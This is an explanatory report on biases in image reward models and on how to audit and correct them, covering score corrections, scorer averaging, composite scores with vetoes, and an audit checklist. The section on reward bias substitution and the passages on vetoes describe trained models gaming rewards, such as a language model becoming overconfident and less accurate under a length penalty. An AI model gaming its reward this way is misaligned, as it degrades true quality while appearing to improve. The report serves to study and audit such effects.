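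The correction can also remove credit that an image deserves for its quality. A well-drawn face may look more attractive than one with misshapen eyes, and a good scorer should rate it higher. If only 0.5 of the 0.8-point slope comes from attractiveness and the other 0.3 from better drawing, the right correction would give both portraits the same score. Portrait 2 scores higher in the table only because the correction also subtracts the credit for better drawing. An auditor can reduce this error by estimating the slope from counterfactual pairs or by including a separate measure of image faults in the regression.

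When each generator is fitted separately, the best β₁ keeps its average score unchanged on the images used for fitting. A generator that produces unusually attractive faces therefore keeps its advantage on a leaderboard, and the correction only reorders its own portraits. To compare generators, an auditor could estimate the slope within each generator, then apply one slope and one constant to all of them.

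The reported correlations also depend on an automatic predictor of attractiveness, which matched CelebA's yes/no label for 81% of the validation images. Mannering and colleagues used the same predictor to make the correction and to test it, and they acknowledge that the corrected scores inherit its biases. They did not test whether corrected scores agree better with human judgements of image quality. Human ratings of attractiveness and image quality for a few hundred portraits would help to check both the predictor and the corrected scores.

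### Averaging several scorers

Combining scorers with opposite biases can partly cancel those biases. In their inpainting study, Yuan and colleagues ranked the 16 candidate fillings for each picture with nine scorers, then averaged each candidate's ranks. Using ranks avoids mismatched units but discards how far apart the scores were. They used the candidates with the best and worst average ranks as the training pair.

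The table gives GPT-4's ratings, out of 100, of the trained models' pictures on two benchmarks.

| Scorer used for training | BrushNet, BrushBench | BrushNet, EditBench | FLUX.1 Fill, BrushBench | FLUX.1 Fill, EditBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.4 | 57.0 | 83.9 | 67.0 |
| HPSv2 | 79.9 | 57.7 | 84.7 | 68.2 |
| PickScore | 82.7 | 59.6 | 84.2 | 67.1 |
| Average rank of nine | 82.2 | 59.0 | 84.6 | 67.5 |

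The average never beat the better of HPSv2 and PickScore, but it always beat the worse one. Averaging is therefore useful mainly when nobody knows which scorer suits a generator.

In the 2025 version of the study, Yuan and colleagues suggested that averaging works because it weakens the biases of individual scorers. GPT-4's colour ratings in the 2026 version only partly support this. With BrushNet, the colour rating for the average was about three quarters of the way from PickScore's result to HPSv2's, so the other seven scorers probably favour vivid colour more than PickScore does. Yuan and colleagues also found that a variant of their method, which used the averaged rankings more directly in training, amplified biases that the scorers share. To offset this, they gave more weight to CLIPScore and Perception Encoder, neither of which had preference training.

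Averaging can't remove a bias that all the scorers share. If the biases of nine scorers were unrelated and similar in size, averaging would reduce their typical size to a third. If the biases had a correlation of 0.5 with one another, the remaining fraction would be

√((1 + 8 × 0.5) / 9) ≈ 0.75

Such correlations are likely because several of these scorers share a base model or training data. An auditor should therefore try to average scorers that have different base models and different raters, and run the same bias test on the average as on each scorer.

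### Changing the training

A developer who can retrain a scorer can change the votes or images it is trained on, or both. Retraining on deliberately one-sided votes can move a gender gap in either direction, so carefully balanced votes might reduce one.

Ban and colleagues trained the Arena reward model, mentioned earlier and published in October 2026, on about 5 million votes on images from more than 100 generators. They filtered out careless voters and randomly varied the training images' brightness, contrast and saturation while leaving the votes unchanged. If a picture wins whether it is slightly brighter or slightly darker, its exact brightness becomes less useful for predicting the vote.

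The changes were at most 5% in either direction. In the earlier editing formula, k ranged from 0.95 to 1.05, while a typical audit might test values from 0.5 to 1.5. Suppose saturation varies between training images with a standard deviation of 25%. In a simple linear model, random changes of up to 5% would weaken a learned link between saturation and votes by only about 1%. Such small changes may make the scorer steadier under minor edits, but they are unlikely to remove a bias towards vivid colour.

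Ban and colleagues did not train a version without these changes, so their results don't show whether the method reduced any bias. They could test this by training both versions on the same votes and comparing their dose-response curves. Larger random changes might have more effect, but they would also make it harder for the model to learn from prompts that ask for dim light or muted colours.

More votes don't solve the problem either, because if voters favour attractive faces, a scorer trained on five million votes will only learn that preference more precisely. Generators trained with the Arena model improved as its training data grew from about 10,000 votes to the full set, but Ban and colleagues did not measure whether the model's biases shrank.

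Changing the question raters are asked could reduce a bias before it enters the data. Mannering and colleagues consider their finding about question wording more durable than their score correction because it addresses the source of the bias. They also suggest testing ImageReward's procedure, in which raters describe and grade each picture before ranking it, since this may draw attention to image quality. They have not tested whether that procedure explains ImageReward's weaker response to attractive faces.

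### Separate scores for preference, content and additions

Ban and colleagues also combined a preference scorer with their checklists for requested content and unwanted additions. After rescaling each score, they calculate

total = preference + requested content + g × absence of unwanted additions

where g is 1 for prompts that a language model labels strict and 0 for the rest.

They also added vetoes for two known faults, garbled text and an unwanted drift towards photographs. If a picture has either fault, a positive preference score becomes zero, while a negative one stays as it is. For example, a picture with scores of 1.2 for preference, −0.3 for content and 0.5 for additions would normally total 1.4, but it totals 0.2 if it has garbled text.

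They trained versions of FLUX.2-dev with different combinations, using either the Arena model or PickScore as the preference score. Gemini 3.5 Flash then compared each version's pictures with the original generator's on 1,000 prompts. The table gives the share of comparisons each version won, with a margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points.

| Scores used in training | With the Arena model | With PickScore |
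|---|---|---|
| Preference only | 50.7% | 46.1% |
| Preference and requested content | 58.9% | 57.7% |
| All three, with additions penalized for every prompt | 60.5% | 52.0% |
| All three, with additions penalized for strict prompts only | 64.2% | 58.1% |
| The same, with vetoes | 63.5% | 57.1% |
| Averaged weights of the last two generators | 66.0% | 62.6% |

The content checklist alone won only 36.6% of comparisons, so the preference score contributed something useful. Adding the checklist to the preference score greatly improved results with both scorers. Penalizing unwanted additions on strict prompts clearly helped with the Arena model but made almost no difference with PickScore. The paper's text gives gains of 7.1 and 4.9 points for this step, but its table gives 5.3 and 0.4. All these results come from single training runs, and the researchers picked the best of five checkpoints using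 the same prompts.

The vetoes did not raise the overall win rate, but they changed why pictures won. Clean text accounted for 9% of wins with vetoes and 3% without. When the researchers instead gave pictures extra reward for avoiding the faults, the win rate with the Arena model fell to 52.6%. Unlike a veto, which only removes reward, an extra reward gives the generator something new to exploit.

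The main benefit of separate scores is that an auditor can see why one picture beat another. They don't correct the preference score. If the preference score gives an attractive face a lead of one standard deviation, that lead still counts in full towards the total unless a veto applies.

### When a correction creates another bias

Removing one bias can cause a generator to exploit another, which Lamparth, Fein and colleagues call reward bias substitution. In their 2026 paper, *Reward Bias Substitution*, they trained a small language model with a reward that penalized long answers. At the strongest penalty, average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens, but the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56% to 41%. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy, so the penalty caused both changes.

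These experiments used language models, so they don't show that the same thing happens with image scorers. The paper's theory covers any single-number reward, including an image score. Lamparth and colleagues prove that results on a fixed set of outputs can't always distinguish a successful correction from one that shifts the problem elsewhere or lowers true quality. Two generators can look the same in such a test but respond differently to the corrected score. One might raise its score by adding detail, and the other by making faces younger.

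*Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) describes an effect in image classifiers where reducing a network's reliance on one misleading cue increases its reliance on another. The effect was reported in 2023 and named after the game Whac-a-Mole. This is indirect evidence about reward models, because classifiers assign labels rather than scores.

Ban and colleagues show the closest example for image generation. Training on preference alone led to generic decoration and missing content. Adding the content checklist brought back requested objects but also encouraged extra ones, such as a solid wooden horse in a scene where toys should appear only as shapes in steam. Penalizing additions for every prompt then reduced one background to plain white. These are selected pictures from trained generators, so they illustrate the risk but don't show how often it occurs.

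A correction for attractiveness could create a gender gap. Suppose the predictor gives women an average attractiveness of 0.6 and men 0.4, and a scorer gives both groups the same average score. Subtracting 0.8 points per unit of attractiveness would lower women's average score by 0.16 points relative to men's. Mannering and colleagues did not report how their correction affects scores by gender, age or skin tone.

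A correction can also work on average across prompts but fail among images made from the same prompt, which are the ones a user compares. Lamparth and colleagues applied a published length correction to five language reward models. Across all prompts together, the average size of the correlation between length and score fell from 0.316 to 0.037. But among answers to the same prompt, the four strongest models now favoured shorter answers, and for three of them the correlation was larger in size than before the correction. Mannering and colleagues also report correlations that combine many prompts, so their correction needs to be checked among images from the same prompt.

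Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing a correction with at least two unrelated generators, using either best-of-n selection or a short training run. For images, an auditor could select the best of 16 pictures for each prompt, once with the original score and once with the corrected score, then compare the selected pictures' colour, detail, faithfulness to the prompt, and apparent age, gender and skin tone. This would detect a shift only in the properties the auditor measures.

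### A checklist for judging an audit

An audit should first state what the score is supposed to measure. A reader can then check the following points:

- The audit uses photographs as well as generated images, so that a quirk of one generator doesn't pass for a general preference. The LAION predictor's apparent taste for darker skin on generated portraits did not carry over to photographs.
- Placebo edits accompany the main edits. Without them, a penalty for any tampering can look like a response to the property under test.
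- The audit repeats the test with several prompts, but gives both pictures in a pair the same prompt each time. This guards against results that depend on one wording and against shifts in score caused by the prompt alone.
- The scores are in comparable units. Otherwise, a real effect can look negligible, as HPSv2's response to skin lightness did.
- The significance tests allow for the number of comparisons and treat repeated images of one person as a single unit. Otherwise, some chance differences will look like biases.
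- The audit names the exact version of the scorer, since a result for one version may not apply to another. HPSv2.0 clearly favoured men in one test and HPSv2.1 did not.
- The audit reports a practical effect, such as the predicted share of raters, the number of images that cross a cutoff or the change among best-of-n winners. A small p-value or a high correlation can come from a difference too small to matter.
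- If the audit claims to have corrected a bias, it also reports what happened to other properties and to agreement with people. This guards against replacing one bias with another.

The study of attractive faces by Mannering and colleagues meets several of these standards, including using photographs, varying the prompts and stating the scorer version. It also corrects the main tests of its human raters for multiple comparisons. It has no dedicated placebo edit, although its edits to 39 other attributes show that changing a face doesn't always raise the score. It falls short mainly on practical effect. It reports the scorers' responses mostly as correlations, and its Elo simulation measures the effect on human rankings, not on scores.
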